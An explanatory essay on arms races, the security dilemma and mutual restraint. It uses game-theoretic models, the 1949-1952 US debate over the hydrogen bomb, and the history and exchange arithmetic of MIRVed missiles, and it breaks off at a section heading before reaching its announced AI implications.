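# Weapons that left rival states less secure, the treaties that gave them up, and what they suggest for AI

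## How a new weapon can make both sides less safe

An arms race is a competition in which rival states add to their weapons because each fears what the other has or may soon have. The first state to field a new kind of weapon usually benefits for a while. Then its rival builds the same weapon or a counter to it, and in some cases both end up in more danger than before. Strategists have made that claim about the hydrogen bomb, missiles with several warheads, defenses against missiles, intermediate-range missiles in Europe and biological weapons. Governments gave up or limited most of these by treaty, and some of the treaties have since ended. Proposals for rival states to jointly hold back parts of artificial intelligence rely on this history, so it matters whether the claim is true, and for which weapons.

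### The security dilemma

The basic idea predates the missile age. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) argued that groups living side by side without a common government, as states do, have to worry about attack, so they gather power. This alarms their neighbors, who prepare for the worst, which gives the first group new cause for worry. In his account, this can start even if no group is aggressive. Herz called the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" and thought it as old as human society.

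Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The British navy is one of his examples. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so any country with a coast had reason to fear it, whatever Britain intended. People within a country seldom have this problem, because they can protect themselves in ways that don't threaten their neighbors, such as putting bars on their windows.

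The dilemma is much worse at some times than at others. Jervis attributed the difference to whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

### Offense, defense and telling them apart

Jervis defined offense as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He split this into two questions, one about money and one about timing.

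Whether an arms race dies out or keeps growing can depend on how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. In a hypothetical case where offsetting a dollar costs fifty cents, one state adds $100 million of arms, its rival restores its position with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the race dies out. If offsetting a dollar instead costs $1.50, the spending goes from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million and keeps growing. Arms-race stability means that neither side is pressed to build more because of what the other builds.

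Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first with the forces it has now. If striking first would bring an advantage, each government in a crisis has to fear that the other has noticed this too, and waiting becomes risky even for a government that wants peace. A weapon that is too cheap to start a spending race can still undermine crisis stability if it gives an advantage to whoever fires first.

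Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense matter as much as the balance itself. In 1914 the continental powers thought that whichever army moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the enemy's mobilization. But trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches without frightening each other.

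His other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a state can arm defensively without frightening others. Peaceful states can then recognize each other, an aggressor's weapons purchases give warning, and a ban on offensive weapons becomes an obvious treaty to sign. Fortresses are the standard example of a defensive weapon. Russia's broad railway gauge is a more unusual one, since it complicated supply both for armies invading Russia and for Russian armies invading other countries.

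Many people have doubted that offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive because they can't be used until the enemy arrives. Jervis conceded that in many cases no judgment is possible, but he held that some weapons are clearly enough one or the other, and that the security dilemma nearly disappears where they are.

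### What changes with nuclear weapons

In nuclear strategy, a defensive weapon can be more threatening than an offensive one. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second-strike force consists of the weapons that would survive such an attack and could retaliate. Neither superpower could shield its cities, so each relied on its second-strike force for safety. Strategists therefore came to fear counterforce, the targeting of the enemy's weapons rather than its cities, and to regard a missile suited only to hitting cities as comparatively safe. By the same logic, an interceptor that protects cities is a threat, because its owner might strike first and count on stopping any missiles fired in return. The 1972 ABM Treaty limited such interceptors partly to prevent this.

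Missile submarines were Jervis's favorite example of a weapon that lets both sides feel safe. They are hard to find and are not the main means of attacking the other side's missile submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without the other having to respond. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so each one a side adds may endanger the other. Jervis's two variables combine to give four situations, each with a nuclear version.

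| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Most dangerous: arms races are likely and crises reward the first blow. Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Both sides rely on well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay. Both sides rely on missile submarines, and both have learned to find them. | Safest. Both sides rely on missile submarines that neither can find. |

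The nuclear versions in the right-hand column assume that neither government takes limited nuclear war seriously. Jervis warned that missiles with several warheads (MIRVs) could bring back the situation in the top-left cell.

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, was less sure that anyone could sort weapons this way. A missile submarine might be very good both at surviving an attack and retaliating, and at creeping close to a coast to strike without warning. He thought analysts would disagree and new technology would keep changing their answers, sometimes within a year. He still found it useful to ask which inventions both superpowers might wish had never happened. Two of his candidates were the hydrogen bomb, which had made intercontinental missiles economical, and missile guidance accurate enough to destroy other missiles.

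A harder objection, much of which comes from Jervis's own argument, is that if second-strike forces survive almost anything the rival builds, a new weapon wastes money and leaves safety about where it was. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes a school of thought that holds that nuclear weapons have made the details of the military balance largely superfluous. On that view, several famous arms races did little harm. Jervis agreed that a state with a secure second-strike force has no purely military reason to match each increase. But he noted that if either side believes superiority matters, it will matter in bargaining, because the side that feels stronger is more likely to stand firm.

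### A small game

The way two sensible governments can both lose is easiest to see with numbers. Take two equal rivals and score the security of each, higher being better. Before the weapon exists, neither can build it and each gets 3. Once it becomes possible, each must choose without knowing the other's choice, and one state's payoffs look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
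| **Hold back** | 3 | 1 |
| **Build** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, a state scores 4 by building the weapon and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the state scores 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both build and end up with 2, down from 3 before the invention. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players end up worse off without either making a mistake.

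British officials reasoned this way in a 1903 army memorandum, quoted by Jervis, on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if only it built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The officials favored building, but they never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

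The table assumes that both states are worse off when both have the weapon, which a historian would have to show. The assumption is false for some weapons. If two rivals replace vulnerable bombers with submarines that neither can find, both may well be better off, and the bottom-right number would then be higher than 3.

If the payoff for building alone drops from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because the lead would be too short to use, holding back becomes the better reply to a rival that holds back (3 against 2.5). Building is still the better reply to a rival that builds (2 against 1). Both sides holding back and both sides building are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by switching alone. This game is called the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit.

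Which equilibrium the two states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Building is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Holding back is at least as good as building only when *p* is 2/3 or more. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back will build, even though it would prefer that neither state did.

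The same calculation shows why vulnerability matters so much. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, which scores 1 in the table, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. If that score rises to 1.5, because the state's forces would survive well enough for it to catch up later, the required probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Around 1960 some American analysts argued on similar grounds that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack.

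### How fast cheating comes to light

Suppose instead that building alone is still worth 4, but the two states face the choice again every period. Each holds back as long as it believes the other is holding back, and builds in every period after it catches the other building. Let *d* be the weight a government gives next period's security relative to this period's, so *d* = 0.9 means it values next period's security nine-tenths as much.

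A state that keeps to the bargain gets 3 every period, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats unnoticed for *k* periods gets 4 in each of them and 2 in every period after that, a total of (4 − 2*d*<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − *d*). Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

*d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

With *d* = 0.9, the left side is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so restraint can survive a detection lag of up to six periods. A less patient government, with *d* = 0.8, can be trusted only if its rival would catch it within three periods. Detection must also be faster when a state would gain more from having the weapon alone. If building alone were worth 5, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 2/3, and the longest tolerable lag would be three periods even with *d* = 0.9.

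This is the case for verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. Jervis cautioned that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a rival will not turn aggressive later, but it relieves present worries and gives warning. Schelling added that knowing what the rival has can slow a race even without any limits on weapons. If each side feels safe so long as the other has less than twice as many missiles, accurate counts might let both stop at a modest number, while ignorance pushes both to keep building. But he noted that information good enough to reassure an enemy may also help it choose targets.

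Two of the model's assumptions make restraint easier to sustain. The first is that the cheated state can still catch up after the *k* periods. A weapon decisive enough to prevent that would remove the punishment for cheating. The second is that there are no false alarms.

### Arms control between enemies

Rivals do not have to become friends to escape these games. That was the central idea of *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a young specialist in nuclear strategy. They wrote that the military relation between potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition" (reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. Schelling and Halperin treated arms control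 as part of military strategy, and admitted that collaborating with potential enemies "is not a concept that comes naturally" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control*, 2019).

Arms control may therefore mean more weapons of a safer kind rather than fewer weapons. It does not require trust, and Schelling thought that a pretense of trust might even get in the way of a real understanding. It may not require a treaty either. When he wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had for some time refrained from nuclear tests without a formal agreement, each presumably expecting the other to resume if it did. Mutual restraint here means any arrangement, written or tacit, in which each rival forgoes a capability on condition that the other does too.

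The sharpest disagreement is about what causes wars. If aggressive governments cause them, and weapons matter mainly because of who holds them, then negotiators should try to keep the better weapons with less aggressive governments. *The Purposes of Arms Control* calls this arms control for advantage and treats it as a coherent way of preventing war. The idea of the security dilemma can mislead leaders who face an aggressive government. Jervis himself observed that British leaders, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started, thought Hitler had limited grievances and conciliated him. It is also hard for a peaceful state to prove that it is peaceful. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery 2006) argues that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offense and defense differ and neither has the advantage.

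Judging whether a particular weapon was a trap means answering three questions that theory cannot settle: whether both sides' security fell, whether they could have forgone the weapon, and whether any restraint lasted. Each side's security should be compared with what it would have been if both had held back, so any answer involves some guesswork. A comparison with the year before the weapon appeared can mislead, because the rival may have been growing stronger anyway. Forgoing the weapon was possible only if both governments might have accepted the bargain and each could have caught the other cheating in time, which a proposal alone doesn't establish. Restraint can fail even while a treaty remains in force, because one party may secretly violate it for decades. A treaty can also end without any cheating because one side no longer wants the deal.

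## The hydrogen bomb and the 1949 proposal to forgo it

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and President Truman announced it on September 23. Several American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It would get much of its energy from nuclear fusion, and its power would have no obvious upper limit. Nobody yet knew how to make one. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons program, asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash program, and they advised against it. Two of them also wanted other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon, which would not have required anyone to dismantle weapons because no country had a hydrogen bomb yet.

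### What the advisers recommended

The General Advisory Committee met on October 29 and 30, 1949, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority program to build the hydrogen bomb. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they called for studies of how to produce more fissionable material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

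The committee objected to the Super because of its scale. Majority members estimated that it would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the existing atomic bomb and destroy 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy, roughly as its two-thirds power. The committee thought the weapon could not be confined to military targets. It was also unsure whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs did. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

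Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex. They wrote that the Super "should never be produced" and might become a weapon of genocide. They wanted the United States to renounce it whatever the Soviet Union did. They thought that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

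Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex. They condemned the weapon more strongly than the majority did, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they left more room for the United States to build it. They proposed inviting the nations of the world to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build the weapon. Their annex does not specify what the United States should do if Moscow refused, but according to the main report, some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response.

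### A pledge that outsiders could check

Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work even without a system of control, because a violator would have to test the weapon. The committee had concluded that only a full-scale test would show whether a given model worked, and that many tests might be necessary. Fermi and Rabi judged it highly probable that other countries could detect such a test by physical means. American monitors had just detected the much smaller Soviet atomic test. If the Soviet Union did test a hydrogen bomb, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

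A ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. It would therefore have avoided the problem that defeated the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. That plan required an elaborate international authority, and the Soviet Union had repeatedly rejected it.

The pledge's weakness was that a government could finish its calculations and prepare a device in secret, so its rival would learn of the violation only from the explosion. Under the detection-lag condition, the pledge could deter cheating only if the rival still had time to catch up after the explosion.

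### The case for going ahead

Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, had called on October 5 for an intensive effort to develop the Super. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez also pushed for it, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. In a *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss argued that the weapon might be critically useful against a large enemy force or an invasion fleet. Warnings about the horror of a new weapon of mass destruction did not persuade him to oppose it, because scientists had described the atomic bomb in similar terms before it was built.

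*Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), which Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, sent to Truman, set out the commissioners' divided views. Three opposed developing the bomb at that time, but Strauss and Gordon Dean disagreed. Dean warned that publicly renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, shake Western Europe's confidence and have no good effect on the Kremlin. He also thought Soviet leaders might delay an aggressive war if they knew that a single American weapon could obliterate Moscow.

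Yet Dean and Strauss proposed first approaching the Soviets in secret about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and going ahead with the bomb if the attempt failed or looked hopeless. The commissioners also told Truman, in one sentence, that two of the advisers would forgo the weapon only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same. Elsewhere in the memorandum, they said they believed the United States could detect the first Soviet test.

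McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that nobody presented Truman with any choice besides renouncing the bomb alone and building it as fast as possible. This is slightly too strong, because the commissioners' memorandum had given Truman the elements of a conditional offer by November 9. But nobody had combined them into a plan for a test ban, and nobody, including Fermi and Rabi, lobbied for one. There is no record that anyone asked the two to elaborate on their idea.

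The Joint Chiefs of Staff persuaded Truman by arguing that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that an American decision to forgo it would not stop others from developing it. Both points were reasonable, but they covered only the cases in which one side or neither held back. The Chiefs left out the case in which both sides did, as British officials had when they debated the Seistan railway in 1903.

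On January 31, 1950, Truman met for seven minutes with his secretaries of state and defense and with Lilienthal. According to one official, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. He announced that day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and in March he ordered an all-out effort. Bundy thought Truman's decision was right, given how his advisers had framed the question.

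### The attempt to postpone the first test

By early 1951, American physicists had a much more promising approach to building a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he could not imagine the committee taking the same tone in 1949 if it had known what it later learned. Some of the support for restraint had rested on doubt that the bomb would work.

The last attempt at a ban came from Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research in the Second World War. He and Oppenheimer served on a panel of disarmament consultants that the State Department convened in April 1952. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on May 6 that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. Washington would then find out, without inspecting Soviet territory,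 whether the Soviets kept their word. He called this an illustration and not a firm proposal. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that American policy insisted on disclosure and verification before any disarmament, and that a deal without inspection would suggest that disclosure and verification were unnecessary.

During the summer the panel turned the idea into a case for postponing the first test, which the government had scheduled for November. Its members argued that a successful test would show the Soviets that the weapon was possible and spur them to match it. They also thought that the United States and Western Europe had more targets suited to a hydrogen bomb than the Soviet bloc did. A ban could keep the weapon from ever existing only if it took effect before anyone tested one.

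Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, made the main argument against delay. He reasoned that if a ban favored the United States, the Soviets would use the time to catch up and then break it. Monitoring from outside the Soviet Union might not always work, and Moscow would never accept the inspectors who would then be needed. He thought an American lead might even frighten the Soviets into a disarmament agreement.

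An expert on the Soviet Union had given the panel a similar view. He thought the Soviets would pursue such weapons in any case and saw no reason to delay the American ones, according to minutes that Bundy, then the panel's secretary, took and enclosed with the *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952).

By September the consultants were unsure whether to submit a report at all. According to a record in the Truman Library (1952), Allen Dulles, a panel member and CIA official, told Secretary of State Dean Acheson about the worry that journalists would get hold of it. The panel did submit its paper, but Acheson and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett dismissed it in October, and Truman never saw it.

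### The tests, and how far behind the Soviets were

| Date | Country | Approximate yield | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | 10 megatons | The first full-scale thermonuclear explosion, from an experimental device |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | 0.4 megatons | A partly thermonuclear bomb |
| November 22, 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | The first full-fledged Soviet hydrogen bomb |

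A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons.

Strauss took the Soviet test of 1953, nine months after the American one, as proof that Truman had acted just in time. He argued that if the United States had waited for that test before starting work, it might never have had time to catch up. But the Soviet bomb of 1953 was not equal to the American device. The American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb* dates the first full-fledged Soviet weapon to 1955, three years after the American test.

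Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, used this gap to argue that waiting would have been safe. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged that the committee's advice had been basically correct. In Bundy's summary of York's book *The Advisors*, the United States could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still had ample time to develop weapons essentially equal to the Soviet ones. Its far larger stock of fission bombs would have protected it meanwhile. Two weeks after its 1952 hydrogen test, the United States tested a fission bomb of about half a megaton, more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

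Bundy found this persuasive technically but not politically. A president who had renounced the bomb and then had to announce a Soviet success would have suffered severe political damage, even if the country was still safe. A test ban would have reduced that damage, because the Soviets would have broken a promise by testing.

### Whether Stalin would have held back

York's comparison shows how much the United States risked by waiting, but not whether the Soviets would have waited too. The best-known witness on that question is Andrei Sakharov, who made the key contribution to the Soviet weapon of 1955 and later became a dissident. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken any American move to abandon or suspend the work as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have pressed on in either case. Sakharov knew the program from the inside, but he was a young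 physicist at the time and took no part in Stalin's decisions.

Soviet records support him on the timing. In November 1945 a Soviet envoy questioned the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about reports of a superbomb. By June 1948, more than a year before the American debate, the Soviet physicist Igor Tamm had been assigned to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and he brought Sakharov into the work, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, told the Nuclear Museum that Russian declassification has made very extensive sources available for the years up to the mid-1950s.

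The records also contain some evidence for the other side. The Soviet government ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb in February 1950, a few weeks after Truman's announcement. The announcement may have turned a study into a full program, or the successful atomic test of August 1949 may simply have freed people and money for the next weapon.

The evidence is therefore strong that American restraint alone would not have ended Soviet research. The evidence that Stalin would have rejected a test ban is weaker, because the ban would have allowed research and nobody ever offered it. He did have a good reason to refuse, since the United States was far ahead in atomic bombs and a ban would have preserved that lead while closing off a way around it. Unlike the equal rivals in the simple game, the two countries did not stand to gain equally from holding back. Acceptance therefore looks unlikely,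 but York's argument implies that asking would have carried little risk for the United States. Bundy, a friend of Oppenheimer who took part in the 1952 effort, claimed only that an opportunity "may have been missed".

The Soviet Union later accepted a test ban without inspectors. The treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect, because the two governments could not agree on inspections, and both continued testing underground. An earlier moratorium had ended in 1961, when the Soviets resumed testing. Burr and Montford (2003) note in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that American presidents had also faced pressure to end it. By 1963 both sides had hydrogen bombs, so the treaty came too late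 to keep the weapon from being developed, as Fermi and Rabi had wanted.

### Whether the bomb made both sides less safe

The commissioners had told Truman in 1949 that by 1956 the Super might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy in retaliation, compared with continuing to build fission bombs. They said it might also leave the United States more exposed than the Soviet Union, because a ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft.

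But without the hydrogen bomb the two countries would still have had growing stocks of fission bombs. A witness told the disarmament panel in June 1952 that a single improved fission bomb could already destroy any American city except a very few of the largest. The hydrogen bomb made the potential destruction much worse and, as Schelling noted, made intercontinental missiles economical. It was probably a net loss for the United States, which had been well ahead in fission bombs. Whether it was a net loss for the Soviet Union is harder to judge, because it let the Soviets get far more destructive power from a limited supply of fissionable material, and so helped them escape an inferiority that a ban would have preserved.

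The bomb may also have made war less likely, which would weigh against these losses. Winston Churchill suggested in 1955 that safety might become "the sturdy child of terror". The consultants had debated the same possibility in 1952, when they discussed atomic stockpiles. One member wondered whether atomic weapons were the only sufficient deterrent to war. According to Bundy's minutes, others replied that leaders living with large stockpiles would have to decide against war every time the question arose, and that sooner or later some ruling group might find the tension intolerable and strike first. No nuclear war followed, which fits the deterrence argument, but large fission arsenals might have deterred war just as well. Bundy conceded in 1982 that some features of thermonuclear warheads could help a sober policy of deterrence.

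## Missiles with several warheads

In the mid-1960s the American and Soviet nuclear forces seemed to be settling into a stalemate in which neither side could destroy enough of the other's weapons to escape retaliation. The United States had publicly fixed its force at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 missiles on 41 submarines. The Soviet Union had several hundred land-based missiles, had begun to harden their silos and was building missile submarines. Brendan Green and Austin Long describe this period in a chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016), and write that better accuracy, higher yields and the MIRV ended the hope of stability. A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, is one of several warheads on a single missile, each aimed at its own target.

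### How one missile hits several targets

A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and its payload then coasts through space. If the missile carries one warhead, the booster's speed and direction when the engines stop determine where it lands. A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small extra stage, the bus, which has its own guidance and thrusters. The bus releases the warheads one at a time, changing its speed and direction slightly between releases. Until it has finished, a single interceptor might stop several warheads. According to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), Russia's new Yars-M missile reportedly shortens this process by giving each warhead its own propulsion.

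The American Polaris submarine missile carried three warheads but could not aim them separately, so they fell around a single target. Later missiles carried smaller warheads and could aim each at a different target. The silo-based Minuteman III had three warheads of 170 kilotons each, while earlier Minuteman missiles had one of 1.2 megatons. The submarine-based Poseidon could carry up to 14 warheads of 40 kilotons each.

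Dividing the payload did not increase the area a missile could devastate. Because area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of yield, the Minuteman III's three warheads together would devastate about a fifth less than the single large one. But they could hit three targets, and against a silo accuracy matters more than yield. A warhead's power to destroy a hardened target rises roughly in proportion to

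*Y*<sup>2/3</sup> / *r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *Y* is the yield and *r* is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. Halving *r* therefore does as much as multiplying the yield by eight. When the Air Force replaced the Minuteman III's guidance system in the 1970s and doubled its accuracy, each 170-kiloton warhead became about as dangerous to a silo as the old 1.2-megaton warhead had been.

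### Why the United States built them

Pentagon planners worked out the idea of putting several warheads on the Minuteman missile in 1962 and 1963, and development began in 1964. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the program public in *Life* magazine in September 1967. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* sets out the reasons that McNamara and other officials gave for it over the following years.

One purpose of MIRVs was to get through Soviet missile defenses. The Soviets were building interceptors around Moscow, and American officials feared that they might convert a large air defense network to the same purpose. Enough warheads arriving together would exhaust any such system. However, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter told the Senate in 1969 that warheads that could not be aimed separately would be enough for that, and that MIRVs were really meant for hitting dispersed targets. In March 1974 Defense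 Secretary James Schlesinger testified that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviets had no missile defenses. But by then the ABM Treaty had limited those defenses for nearly two years, and American MIRVs had been in service even longer, so Soviet defenses cannot have been the only reason for them.

Cost was another reason for MIRVs, since McNamara wanted to cover more targets without buying more missiles. The Air Force at first disliked the idea because its planners saw that MIRVs would undercut their case for a larger Minuteman force. Its bomber and missile command also preferred large warheads and distrusted complicated machinery. According to Green and Long, civilian officials won the service over partly by agreeing to fund a multi-megaton warhead as well. Green and Long conclude that domestic politics and the military's desire for new weapons explain less of the decision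 to build MIRVs than many accounts suggest. In their view, successive administrations wanted weapons that could destroy silos because they thought Moscow and the allies would draw political conclusions from the nuclear balance, even where it had little military meaning.

Officials also presented the MIRV as a bargaining chip. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress in 1969 that the United States could negotiate over it if the Soviets turned out not to be defending their cities. Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, dismisses this reason in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). He argues that the consequences of MIRVs were easy to foresee and that neither government traded away any such bargaining chips in the arms talks of the 1970s.

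Melvin Laird, defense secretary from 1969 to 1973, made a better case for MIRVs in 1985. The Soviets had been adding 200 to 300 missiles a year while many members of Congress were hostile to military spending, and he thought MIRVs were the only feasible response. He also pointed out that MIRVs would leave the United States with more warheads after a Soviet first strike, since each surviving missile could hit several targets. This second-strike argument is strong for missiles on submarines.

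### The attempts at a test ban

The Air Force and the Navy first flew the Minuteman III and the Poseidon on August 16, 1968. No government would rely on a MIRV bus that had never flown. Radars outside a country's borders can track its missile tests. A ban on MIRV flight tests therefore had the same attraction as the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949. A committee of outside advisers led by John McCloy, a former senior official, told the Nixon administration that the United States could monitor a test ban without inspectors on Soviet soil.

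Senator Edward Brooke introduced a resolution for a mutual halt in June 1969, and in April 1970 the Senate passed a broader version by 72 votes to 6. That month American and Soviet negotiators met in Vienna for a new round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Each side offered to ban MIRVs on terms that suited it. The United States, which had nearly finished its tests, proposed banning testing and deployment but not production. The Soviet Union had yet to begin testing and proposed banning production and deployment but not tests. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that cynics might suspect the two governments of cooperating to avoid a ban while appearing to favor one.

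Washington also attached conditions it could expect Moscow to refuse. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) lists inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites, limits on upgrading those missiles and the dismantling of early warning radars. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, joked with him that the Soviets were smart to suggest banning something only the Americans had. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the offer let the administration appear to favor comprehensive limits.

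Opponents of a ban had a serious argument about verification. The Soviets had tested their largest missile, the SS-9, with three warheads, and Foster told Congress that they might deploy it that way after more ground tests, without further test flights. Krepon correctly replies that these warheads were forerunners of MIRVs and could not be aimed separately, but American officials could not be certain of that at the time.

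A fair ban was much harder to arrange in 1970 than it would have been two years earlier. Before August 1968 neither side had flown a MIRV, so a test ban would have stopped both at the same point. By the Vienna talks, a ban would have left the United States with a nearly proven weapon and the Soviet Union with none. The United States put its first Minuteman IIIs on alert in 1970 and sent the Poseidon to sea in 1971. The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, signed in 1972, limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Green and Long note that limiting launchers gave both countries another reason to add warheads, so in this respect arms control made the problem worse.

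The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them from the mid-1970s on three new missiles, which the West called the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. Senator Henry Jackson had warned in 1972 that the Soviets had 50 percent more launchers and 400 percent more throw weight, the total payload their missiles could carry. He used these figures to argue against restraining the American program. But they were also a reason to seek a ban early, because the American lead lasted about five years and the Soviet advantage in missile size would last much longer.

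### The exchange arithmetic

Suppose two sides each have 1,000 missiles, all in silos, and a single warhead destroys a silo with probability 0.8. One side launches a first strike on the other's silos.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| **Warheads aimed at each silo** | 1 | 2 |
| **Missiles the attacker uses** | 1,000 | 667 |
| **Missiles the attacker has left** | 0 | 333 (999 warheads) |
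| **Missiles the victim has left** | 200 | 40 (120 warheads) |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker has to fire all its missiles to hit every silo once. A fifth of the silos survive, so the victim has 200 missiles left and the attacker has none. A smaller attack doesn't help either. If the attacker fires 500 missiles at 500 silos, it has 500 left and the victim has 600.

With three warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two at each silo, and a silo's chance of surviving both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Attacking all 1,000 silos takes 2,000 warheads, which 667 missiles can carry. That leaves the attacker with 333 missiles and the victim with about 40.

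More generally, let each missile carry *m* warheads, let the attacker aim *k* of them at each silo, and let *p* be the chance that one warhead destroys a silo. Each missile the attacker fires then destroys, on average,

*m*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) / *k*

enemy missiles. With single warheads this figure can never exceed 1, so the attacker uses up its own force at least as fast as it destroys the enemy's. With three warheads per missile and two per silo it is 1.44, and with ten warheads per missile it is 4.8.

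The danger comes from both sides having the same weapon. Whichever side strikes first ends up with 999 warheads against the other's 120, so each government has a reason to fire first even though their forces start out equal. A government can also plan to launch its missiles on warning, before the enemy warheads arrive, so that the attack hits empty silos. But then a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

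These results depend heavily on accuracy and reliability. If *p* is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the victim in the three-warhead case keeps 250 missiles and 750 warheads, and the attacker's advantage is much smaller. The explosion of the first warhead might also disable the second on its way to the same silo. Even 120 surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's largest cities, so the attacker would still be far from safe after coming out ahead in this exchange.

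### The window of vulnerability

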